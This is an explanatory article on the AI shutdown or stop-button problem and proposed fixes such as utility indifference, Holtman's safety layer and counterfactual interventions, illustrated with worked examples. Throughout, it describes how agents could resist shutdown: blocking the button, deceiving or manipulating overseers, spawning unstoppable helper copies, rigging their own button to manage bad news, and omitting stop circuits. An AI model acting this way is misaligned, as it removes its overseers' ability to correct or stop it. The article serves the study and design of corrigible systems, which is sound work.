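# The stop-button problem and solutions that transform the utility function into the computable reals

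## What the stop-button problem is

The stop-button problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that pursues a goal competently and still lets people switch it off. AI safety researchers also call it the shutdown problem or the off-switch problem. It arises because an agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will usually do worse at that goal if it is shut down, so it may have a reason to prevent shutdown. The "stop button" can be any signal for the agent to shut down, such as the press of a physical switch or a typed command.

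In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Later researchers have asked whether this would work against a machine that can foresee being switched off and, if not, whether changing the machine's goal could make it leave its stop button alone. The most ambitious solution would be a single rule that turns any goal into a version under which the machine does its work, obeys the button and otherwise ignores it.

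### A robot on an errand

Suppose a robot is on its way to fetch coffee. Its owner sees that it has misunderstood the instruction, or that it is about to knock someone over, and reaches for the stop button. The usual model of how the robot decides what to do next comes from economics. The robot has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the robot prefers. An action may lead to several outcomes, so the robot multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Here, "prefers" and "believes" refer only to these numbers, not to feelings.

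A system need not contain an explicit list of utilities for the model to apply. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) bases the case for the model on a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann: an agent either behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, or leaves itself open to exploitation. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles without ever improving on where he started.

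Suppose the finished errand is worth 10 to the robot, and shutting down on request is worth 1. The robot moves before its owner and has three options. If it leaves the button alone ("Leave"), the chance of a press is 0.4. If it puts the button out of reach ("Prevent"), the chance falls to 0.01, but the detour reduces the value of the errand by 1. If it provokes its owner into pressing ("Cause"), the chance rises to 0.99. These options correspond to those in a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The robot receives the value of the errand if nobody presses the button and the value of shutting down if somebody does. So Leave has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and Prevent has 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1 = 8.92.

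| Option | Chance of a press | Task value without a press | Expected utility, shutdown worth 1 | Expected utility, shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.4 | 10 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Prevent | 0.01 | 9 | **8.92** | 9.11 |
| Cause | 0.99 | 10 | 1.09 | **19.9** |

If shutdown is worth 1, the robot prevents the button press, giving up one unit of task value to cut the chance of a poor outcome from 40% to 1%. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 doesn't fix this, because the robot then gets itself shut down as fast as it can, before anyone gets coffee.

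### Survival as a means to an end

The robot in the example stays switched on because that helps with the errand, not because it has an instinct for survival. Philosophers call such a reason instrumental, meaning that the agent values something as a means to something else. Omohundro made the argument in 2008 with a chess-playing robot. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so its utility function gives a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applied the point to roboticists' reassurance to nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" Preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes one too, since a utility function that counts only games of chess attaches no penalty to hurting people. Omohundro calls such a tendency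 a "drive", one that the system will follow unless something explicitly contradicts it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the longer passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which applies the same reasoning to a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Russell was replying to commentators who had argued that an AI system would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed self-preservation into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that is otherwise indifferent to whether it is running will avoid shutdown if shutdown would keep it from its objective.

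In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals, including self-preservation, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The strength of the argument depends on how wide that range is, and its limits are discussed below.

### The two-step model and its requirements

Much later work starts from a small formal model in *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, and they treat the shutdown button as the simplest case of correction. They offered their constructions as toy models for studying where the agent's incentives come from, and did not expect anyone to use them in a real machine.

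The agent acts twice. It first picks an action a₁. It then makes an observation o, which tells it among other things whether anyone has pressed the button. Finally it picks a second action a₂. A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence, and the agent works backwards. For every combination of first action and observation, it finds the second action with the highest utility. It then chooses the first action for which

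Σ p(o; a₁) · U(a₁, o, best a₂)

is largest, where the sum runs over the possible observations and p(o; a₁) is the probability of observing o after a₁. In the errand, Leave, Prevent and Cause are the first actions, the observation is "pressed" or "not pressed", and the second action is to shut down or carry on.

Two utility functions go into the construction. The base utility, which they write U_N, describes the ordinary task. The programmers have done their best with it and may have got it wrong, which is why they want a button in the first place. The shutdown utility, U_S, is highest when the agent shuts down safely. The problem is to combine the two into one function U that meets five requirements:

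1. After a press, U makes shutting down the agent's best action.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about by other means.
4. U favours building subordinate or successor agents only insofar as those agents obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the base utility.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five. Others have since shortened or changed the list. Thornley asks only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, that it neither prevent nor cause a press, and that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that it may be good for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe to encourage people to stop it. In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues were concerned about a different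 danger, that an agent that finds shutdown more rewarding than work, and cannot reach its own button, might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. The two positions are compatible, but a good utility function would have to distinguish an agent that reports a fault in itself from one that starts a fire to get attention, since both raise the chance of a press.

The obvious way to combine the two functions, used in the errand example, is to score the sequence by U_N if the button was not pressed and by U_S if it was. The difficulty is that the agent's choices then depend on how the two functions are scaled. Multiplying a single utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all its values, doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximizes it. By itself, then, a shutdown utility that assigns 20 to shutting down and 0 to everything else is equivalent to one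 that assigns 1 and 0. Once it is combined with the base utility, the difference between 20 and 1 determines what the agent does.

Soares and colleagues prove that for any preventive action with a cost there is a threshold, and that the agent prefers this action to leaving the button alone whenever shutdown is worth less than the threshold. Their formula for it is

threshold = v − (q · χ) / δ,

where v is the task value after the preventive action, χ is what prevention costs, q is the chance of no press if the agent leaves the button alone, and δ is the amount by which prevention raises that chance. For the errand this gives 9 − (0.6 × 1) / 0.39, or about 7.46. A mirror-image theorem covers shutdown values that are too high. In the errand the robot starts to favour Cause once shutdown is worth more than 10.

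The robot leaves the button alone when the value of shutdown is between 7.46 and 10. This range exists only because preventing a press reduces the robot's utility. Without that penalty, the lower threshold would also rise to 10, where all three options have an expected utility of exactly 10 and a maximiser has no reason to choose the one its owner prefers. A value inside the range can also stop working if the robot's prospects change. Suppose the value of shutdown is fixed at 9. If the robot learns on the way that the errand is worth 20, Leave gives 15.6 and Prevent gives 18.9, so it prevents the press. If the errand turns out to be worth only 5, Leave gives 6.6 and Cause gives 8.96, so it looks for someone to stop it. The natural remedy is a compensating term that changes with the robot's prospects, and the method that uses one is called utility indifference.

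### Why a hard-wired switch is not enough

An engineer may object that none of this is necessary, because wiring the button to the power supply would let a press stop the machine regardless of its utility function. For simple machines this is the right solution, and Soares and colleagues agree that programming a limited agent to shut down at the press of a button is straightforward.

In the model, though, the wire controls only the second action. It guarantees that the robot shuts down when someone presses the button, which is the first of the five requirements. The robot in the errand already does this, so the wire doesn't change its expected utilities, and Prevent still comes out at 8.92. The problem is in the first action, which the robot chooses by taking into account whether someone will press the button.

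An agent with enough reach has several ways to keep a shutdown from interfering with its task. It can disable the shutdown code or block access to the button. It can persuade or deceive whoever would press the button. It can also have another agent do the task. Take a robot with only its base utility, for which an unfinished errand is worth 0, and a switch that no one can tamper with. Leaving the button alone gives the robot 6. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of utility to start a second robot, without a button, that is certain to finish the errand. That gives it 9, whether or not anyone stops the original. Omohundro expected capable systems to protect themselves in this way, using copies or what he calls proxy agents, spread over different places so that the loss of one matters less. He doubted that barriers would keep a system from modifying its own code. He predicted that it would treat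 any barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by having a proxy run the computation it could not run itself.

Another repair is to keep the agent's goal and add penalties for actions such as deceiving people, touching the button, or building agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues reject this on principle. A penalty for deception leaves the incentive to deceive in place, so it rewards the agent for seeking ways to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if the agent finds none, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to defeat them. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread instead of fixing the heating coil. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem*, calls a construction ad hoc when it depends on a list of which actions count as preventing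 or causing a press. The designer would have to write that list in advance, and might include locking a door but overlook lying.

### What counts as a general solution

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to write a shutdown utility function that makes the agent suspend itself safely, without leaving behind a hidden copy to pursue the old goal or seizing the world's resources to make sure it stays off. The second is to combine that function with the ordinary one so that the button determines which of them the agent pursues, while the agent has no incentive to influence the button. *Utility indifference*, another article on the reference site Arbital, calls this second task the switch problem.

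The shutdown utility is hard to write. A robot halfway through putting up a building can endanger people by stopping immediately, but if it has to dismantle its work first, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. Most formal work, including the 2015 paper, assumes that a suitable shutdown utility is available and studies how to combine it with the robot's normal utility.

A general solution is a rule that works for any task, including tasks its designer has never seen. The rule is an operator T, a function whose inputs and outputs are themselves functions. It combines a base utility U_N with a fixed shutdown utility and returns a transformed utility T(U_N). For every U_N, an agent that maximises T(U_N) should neither resist shutdown nor seek it, and should still do its task. Setting the value of shutdown at 9 works for the errand but is not a general solution, because that number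 was chosen by inspecting one base utility and one set of probabilities.

Even a perfect operator that worked on every base utility would return agents that are poor at some jobs. If a base utility rewards pressed buttons, doing the task conflicts with not causing a press, and the word "otherwise" in the fifth requirement settles the conflict against the task. Recent proposals are slightly less ambitious. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines an operator on reward functions in Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 claims a corrigible counterpart for "nearly any goal".

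One might also require the operator to return computable reals, which are real numbers that some program can approximate to any requested precision. The reason is that an agent that is itself a program can act only on quantities it can compute. Textbook decision theory lets a utility be any real number, but Lopez-Wild develops a version of the theory's founding theorem that respects computability in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*.

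### Limits of the incentive argument

The argument from coffee and chess shows that some agents, in some circumstances, score higher by avoiding shutdown. Whether a particular agent does depends on its goal, its beliefs and what it must give up to resist.

An agent that has finished its task gains nothing by staying on, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds cases where another system can take over the work or the goal itself favours authorised interruption. Russell claimed only that "more or less" any definite objective creates the incentive to stay on. Conitzer proposes using an exception, an AI system whose primary goal is to be off. Thorstad raises a deeper objection, that an agent may have many goals at once. Survival might serve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so without knowing all the goals and their weights, nobody can infer that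 the agent will protect itself.

Formal results on typical goals leave the same gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues found that optimal agents tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as shutdown, because these states close off later options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for moving from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's finding that randomly selected desires produce biases towards certain choices but no guarantees. This weakens the argument as a forecast but matters much less for the design problem, since a general solution has to handle the base utilities for which Prevent is the best choice, however common or rare they are.

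If shutdown is worth 1, the robot prevents the press only when doing so sacrifices less than about 3.55 units of task value. Some agents have no way to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a system that prefers to continue will resist only if it has actions that can affect the interruption and a policy that uses them. Only experiments can show whether trained language models behave like this. *ShutdownMod* (2026), one of several recent attempts to measure it, inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents.

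The robot's choice can depend on how likely it thinks a press is and on what it thinks a press means. If it puts the chance of a press under Leave below 0.12, it does not choose Prevent, because Leave is then worth more than 10 − 9 × 0.12 = 8.92, the value of Prevent. In the errand example, the owner's press is a chance event, like a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead study a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without being sure what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person's decision.

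Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person knows which case holds and presses the button only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot has a reason to keep the button working. If the person instead presses at random with probability 0.4, waiting has an expected value of only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot does better by acting at once. The paper's own example is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a large red off switch.

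Thorstad extends the thought to urgent requests. A person who demands a shutdown gives the agent evidence that continuing will end badly, and an agent that cares about avoiding bad outcomes should take this into account. Soares and colleagues had doubted that this kind of uncertainty would be enough. They imagine a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about what satisfies people but not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

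## Adding a compensating term to the utility function

Setting the value of shutdown at 9 worked in the errand example until the robot's prospects changed. Utility indifference replaces this fixed value with one that changes with those prospects, so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong proposed the method in *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

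### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person holds a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully, and still chose to defect, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail. The designers can't set the two values equal by hand, because they would have to know how much the AI values defection, and if they knew that, they would set that value to zero.

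Armstrong's method doesn't require this knowledge. It uses an event X with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, connected to the explosives so that X = 1 almost certainly sets them off. Group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ the average of those where X = 0. The new utility function leaves the X = 0 worlds as they were and changes the utility u of each X = 1 world to

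u − U₁ + U₀.

Both halves of the group now have the average U₀. If the AI's work is worth 100 when the explosives don't detonate and nothing when they do, the change adds 100 to the utility of every world with a detonation. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising the new function makes the same decisions before X is determined, regardless of the probability that X = 1.

He preferred a quantum measurement to an event that is uncertain only because the agent lacks information. The probability of a quantum outcome stays the same whatever the agent learns. With the other kind of event, if the agent worked out that X = 0 was impossible, calculating U₀ would require dividing zero by zero. A stop button is less suitable in both respects, because a person decides whether to press it and the agent can influence that person.

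Armstrong expected that a machine that rewrites itself would keep the modification unless it had a special reason to drop it. But he warned that the machine might undermine the modification in other ways, for instance by raising the value of defection in worlds where X never takes place.

### The term in the two-step model

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, adapted the method to a button that the agent can affect. In their two-step model, the agent receives the base utility U_N if nobody presses the button. After a press it receives the shutdown utility U_S plus a term f(a₁) that depends only on its first action. To find the right term, they require the two cases to have equal expectations for every first action:

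E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁).

Here E stands for an expected value and the vertical bar means "given". Rearranging gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part of the compensating term adds back the task value the agent loses when someone presses the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either.

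The term f can be calculated even though its definition looks circular. The expectations in the definition depend on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains f. But when the agent chooses its second action, the first is in the past, so f(a₁) is a constant and doesn't affect the choice. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down, and this behaviour determines the expectations needed to calculate f.

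Both cases have the expectation E[U_N | no press; a₁], so the total expected utility of a₁ equals this expectation whatever the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it had only the base utility and were certain that nobody would press the button. It will not give up any base utility to change the chance of a press.

For the errand, the results are as follows.

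| Option | Task value without a press | Compensating term, shutdown worth 1 | Compensating term, shutdown worth 20 | Expected utility in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 9 | −10 | **10** |
| Prevent | 9 | 8 | −11 | 9 |
| Cause | 10 | 9 | −10 | **10** |

The scale of the shutdown utility no longer matters, because the compensating term cancels it. Changes in the robot's prospects don't matter either. If the errand turns out to be worth 20, Leave gives 20 and Prevent gives 19, and if it turns out to be worth 5, they give 5 and 4. The robot also loses its reason to start a second robot, without a button, as insurance. Doing so reduces utility by 1 and protects against an event the robot now treats as impossible, so it gives 9, compared with 10 for Leave.

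But Leave and Cause are tied, and if preventing a press lost no utility, Prevent would also be worth 10. The utility function gives the robot no reason either to interfere with the button or to leave it alone. Its choice then depends on how it breaks ties, and a tiny side benefit can determine that choice. Suppose locking a door would keep the owner away from the button and also keep the corridor clear, improving the errand by 0.01. Locking the door is then worth 10.01, so the robot locks it.

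### No reason to maintain the button

An agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the button has no incentive to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could write software that halts the machines safely after a press, but it won't do so if this takes any extra time or computing power.

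Suppose the robot builds a helper machine. Adding a stop circuit to the helper reduces the value of the errand by 0.01. If the helper has no stop circuit and someone presses the button, the helper keeps running and does damage with a value of −1,000 under the shutdown utility function.

- With the circuit, the compensating term is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, so a press leaves the robot with 1 + 8.99 = 9.99.
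- Without the circuit, the term is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press leaves it with −1,000 + 1,010 = 10.

The robot leaves out the circuit. The damage doesn't affect its choice because the compensating term grows by exactly as much utility as the damage removes. Arbital credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and traces it to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. An agent that can rewrite itself could likewise delete its shutdown function, because the term would make up for any lost utility.

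Soares and colleagues considered this failure the harder one to repair, because it follows from the fourth and fifth requirements themselves. An agent can't act exactly like a maximiser of the base utility before a press and also give up base utility to keep itself stoppable. Someone has to decide how much it should give up, since an agent with no limit might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

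### Arranging to be stopped on bad news

Suppose the robot can gamble the errand on a coin toss that gives it utility 12 on heads and 0 on tails. The gamble's expected utility is 6, so the robot prefers Leave, which gives 10. Now suppose the robot can also rig the button, without losing any utility, so that tails triggers a press. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the errand is worth 12, so the compensating term is 12 − 1 = 11. After tails, the robot receives 1 + 11 = 12, the same as after heads. The rigged gamble therefore has an expected utility of 12, and the robot prefers it to Leave, even though half the time it ends with a stopped robot and no coffee.

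The odds don't affect the value of the rigged gamble, which would still be 12 with a one-in-a-million chance of heads. In the version that Soares and colleagues use, heads gives a utility of 10 and tails gives 0. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5, and one that builds a small arm to press the button on tails expects 10. The second agent behaves as if committing to be stopped after bad luck would prevent the bad luck. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis, criticising a rival theory of rational choice, called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

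A coin and a mechanical arm are harmless, but the same incentive can be dangerous when people control the button. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad news, so that its programmers press it then. Conversely, if people tend to press the button after events that the base utility function scores highly, the agent has a reason to change those people so that they don't.

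Fixing the weights of the two cases in advance to avoid the problem can give the agent a reason to take control of the button. Arbital describes an agent that always gives the base utility a weight of 0.75 and the shutdown utility a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, this agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid hits. It then calculates as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

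Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the agent's assumed chance of a button press to match the real chance. The simplest version of their idea may have no stable answer. Suppose the agent first assumes a 10% chance of a press. It plans to press if the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance 99%. If it then assumes 99%, it does better by pressing only if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1%. Assuming 1%, it returns to its original plan.

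Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button might remove the incentive to manage the news. A commenter on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* maintains that a causal version of indifference does remove it. However, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that one form of indifference is incompatible with consistently sensible betting.

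### Calculating the term at the moment of the press

The gamble works because the compensating term depends only on the first action, so it averages over everything that happens between that action and the button press, including the coin toss. If the term depended on the situation when the button was pressed, a robot whose coin had already come up tails would be compensated for an errand now worth 0, and the rigged gamble would be worth only 6.

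In September 2025, the LessWrong user Raemon published *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, which presents the stop button as an open problem. A commenter replied that Armstrong's indifference, with a known adjustment to stop the agent from managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching from one goal to another.

In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anything presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. A device records his location, calculates the expected travel time to each place and adjusts his reward so that the amount he expects stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10. The method still works if traffic changes during the day, because the calculation uses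 conditions at the time of the press. The button does not need to calculate anything, because the designer can write Bob's utility function in advance as a long list of cases, one for every time and place at which a press might happen. Bob then has a single fixed utility function, and he gains nothing by pressing the button, hiding it or talking Alice out of using it.

The argument succeeds within its stated limits. If the coin has landed on tails and a rigged arm is sure to press the button, there are no worlds without a press, so averaging over them would mean dividing by zero, which Armstrong wanted to avoid. The device avoids this by using the time Bob would take to walk to the bridge from where he now stands, which is defined even if he will never make that walk.

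One remaining difficulty is that the device has to use the same beliefs as Bob. If Bob knows that a closed road puts the bridge 40 minutes away, while the device still uses 20, a press is worth £20 to him. Another is that Bob does nothing to prepare for a change of goal. The commenter points out that he wouldn't sacrifice even a second to take a route that passes near both landmarks. By the same reasoning, he wouldn't spend a second replacing the battery in his receiver. And since he expects the same reward either way, he has no reason to avoid bumping into Alice and setting off the button. So the argument covers switching between goals but gives the agent no reason to keep the switch working, which the fourth requirement addresses.

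### Holtman's safety layer

The most detailed attempt to cover the rest comes from Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the revised version of a 2019 paper. Holtman describes a "safety layer", a transformation that can be applied to the base utility of any utility-maximising agent, and claims that the resulting agent meets all five requirements. The agent acts over many time steps and collects a reward at each. Its utility is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less. Before a press it receives the normal reward R′_N. In the step just after a press it receives the shutdown reward R_S plus a one-off correction, and from then on R_S alone. The correction is

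f_c = V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x),

where x is the state of the world apart from the agent's reward function. V(R′_N, R′_N x) is the total reward that an agent with only the normal reward function would expect from that point on, and V(R_S, R_S x) is the corresponding total for an agent with only the shutdown reward function. As with Bob's device, the comparison starts from the state in which the press happens.

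Holtman tested the layer in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, 10 electric cars or nothing, or it can build 9 petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it. An electric car is always worth 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6.

An agent without the correction lobbies for delay whenever it can. If one round of lobbying postpones the press by two steps or more, the factory closes before anyone presses the button. Holtman also tried changing a fixed reward, as in the errand. When each round of lobbying shifted the press by 0.6 steps, the agent left the button alone if an electric car earned exactly 2 after the press. It lobbied for delay at 1.5 and for an earlier press at 2.5. At every level of lobbying power shown, from 0.2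 to 5, the agent with the correction f_c built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on.

The simulator also reproduced the failures of the earlier term. Holtman let agents gamble one step's production for a chance at 20 cars, with an arm that took no resources to build and pressed the button if they lost. The agent with Holtman's adaptation of the term from Soares and colleagues always took the gamble, even with a 30% chance of winning. The agent with f_c refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted at 60%. It decided on the odds alone, so it had no reason to take bad gambles. But when the odds were good, it still built an arm that pressed its own button, which Holtman counts as a failure of the third requirement. It would not build the arm if doing so used resources and it could take the same gamble without one.

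### What the proofs assume

Holtman proves that the agent behaves exactly like one with only the normal reward function before a press, and exactly like one with only the shutdown reward function after it. The proof rests on three conditions:

- The agent can always find a best action that is certain to leave its reward function unchanged.
- The reward for an event doesn't depend on which reward function the agent contains.
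- The physics of the world doesn't depend on it either.

Without the last condition, the agent has an incentive that Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent builds a detector that reads the agent's reward function and slows the production of electric cars if it finds R_S there. The real agent contains the combined reward function, so the detector goes off only in the hypothetical world used to calculate the subtracted part of f_c. This makes that part smaller and the correction larger, so the agent starts lobbying for an early press to collect the correction. The minus sign is again the cause. Holtman fixes this with a second correction function in which the hypothetical agents are physically identical to the real one, and the proof for this version requires only a form of the first condition.

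That condition can fail too. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it will remove the correction term f_c. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. A larger penalty would increase the number of cars needed to persuade the agent, but it would also lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely hazards such as meteorites, and to give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

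Holtman goes further than Soares and colleagues on the fourth requirement. The agent has a reason to keep its shutdown reward function, because the value subtracted in f_c belongs to a hypothetical agent that still has one. If the real agent loses the function, this value stays the same, so the correction doesn't make up for the loss. If equipment is lost, both agents lose it, and the correction does compensate. In one run, a process was going to disable the electric-car line at step 10. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by building one car fewer, but it didn't. After the button press, it built electric cars until the line failed, and then built nothing. In another run, it interrupted production just before a press it could predict, to build an improved petrol line that it never used.

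Holtman's remedy is another penalty, of 10,000, whenever the total reward available to a shutdown agent would fall below 5. With this penalty, the agent protects the electric line. When it builds a second assembly line, it also chooses one that can be stopped over an equally expensive one that can't. However, the agent no longer acts quite like a maximiser of the base utility, and someone has to choose the values 5 and 10,000.

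The penalty also misses some helpers, such as one that makes only petrol engines, because R_S counts finished cars. For these cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their helpers for their own purposes. The claim that all the requirements are met therefore rests partly on engineering advice and this expectation, as well as on theorems about the agent's behaviour before and after a button press.

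### When avoiding the button pays slightly

The second and third requirements also depend on engineering advice. Holtman ran simulations in which pressing or disabling the button changed the number of cars built in that step. The agent left the button alone if output fell by 1%, and pressed or disabled it if output rose by 1%. If output stayed the same, the agent was indifferent between carrying on, pressing the button and disabling it. Holtman therefore recommends making interference difficult. For example, the factory could stop building petrol cars unless it regularly received a permission message signed with a secret key. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

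Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already found the same sensitivity in a different setting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' uncertain robot is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Carey adds a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, the robot does something worth −50 to the person, whatever the instructions. This 5% risk lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall.

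Programming the robot to obey every shutdown instruction fixes this, and the person can then expect 0.9. But if the robot can take a path on which nobody can give the instruction, a faulty robot takes it. Carey then adds a simple form of indifference, which gives the robot the same utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing once it was within reach of the button. The robot accepts shutdown if the detour gives it slightly less utility than the direct path. If the detour is slightly better for the robot, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour, and the person again expects to lose.

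Carey also considers giving the robot the utility it would have expected from avoiding shutdown altogether, so that it is exactly indifferent. This removes the reward for the detour, but now the robot's best action is often undefined, because several options have the same value. Letting the person break ties doesn't help, because the robot would be tied whenever it could shut down or change the chance of a shutdown, and would have to ask for instructions each time. That would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

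Holtman's proofs avoid undefined choices by giving the agent a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the alphabetically first of the shortest commands. The rule works only if a program can detect exact ties, which ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't guarantee. In the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding errors delayed the button press by one step in a few runs.

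## Transformations that use counterfactuals

Several proposals remove the robot's reason to rig the gamble by giving the words "if nobody presses the button" a different meaning.

### Finding the button unpressed and supposing it unpressed

In the gamble, heads is worth 12, tails is worth 0, and a mechanical arm presses the button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button therefore implies that the coin landed heads. Conditioning on the unpressed button means discarding every case that conflicts with that observation and averaging over the rest. Only heads remains, so the average is 12.

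Intervening starts from a causal model, which describes which events bring about which others. It cuts every link that leads into the button, sets the button to "unpressed" and leaves everything else as it was. On tails the arm still swings, but the button no longer responds to it. The coin keeps its odds, so the average is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. The usual notation marks an intervention with the word "do":

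E[U_N | unpressed; rigged gamble] = 12

E[U_N | do(unpressed); rigged gamble] = 6

Replacing 12 with 6 in the compensating term reduces the robot's gain from the arm but doesn't eliminate it. The term becomes 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot gets 12 after heads and 1 + 5 = 6 after tails. The average is 9, which is still more than the 6 it would get from the same gamble without the arm. The gain disappears only if the robot scores the whole action in the imagined case. The gamble is then worth 6 with or without the arm, so the robot prefers Leave, which is worth 10.

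Intervening also avoids the division by zero that arises once the coin has landed on tails and the arm is sure to press. In the model with the link cut, the value is defined and equals 0.

The LessWrong post *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an agent that ignores whatever leads up to a press of its stop button. It takes no notice of a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when the button is pressed. It has no strong reason to press the button itself, but if someone leaves the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid standing on it.

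The constructions below intervene on different things. One supposes that a person tries to press the button, another supposes that the button is in a given state, and the most recent lets the agent choose whether to obey.

### Supposing that a person tries to press

*Stop button*, another LessWrong post, intervenes on people's wish to press. For any quantity X, write X_s for the value it would have if a person tried to press the button, and X_f for its value if nobody tried. Let B be 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, and 0 otherwise. Let V be the base utility, however badly chosen. The agent then maximises

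U = B_s + V_f.

To calculate this, the agent needs a simulation of the world with an identifiable variable for "a person wants to press the button". The simulation holds that variable fixed, whatever the agent does.

In the errand, Leave is worth 11: 1 because an attempt to press the button would succeed, and 10 because the coffee would arrive if nobody tried. Prevent is worth little more than 9, because an attempt would almost always fail. Provoking the owner is also worth 11, so the robot gains nothing by it. If the robot presses its own button, it gets only 1, because it would fail the errand even if nobody wanted it to stop.

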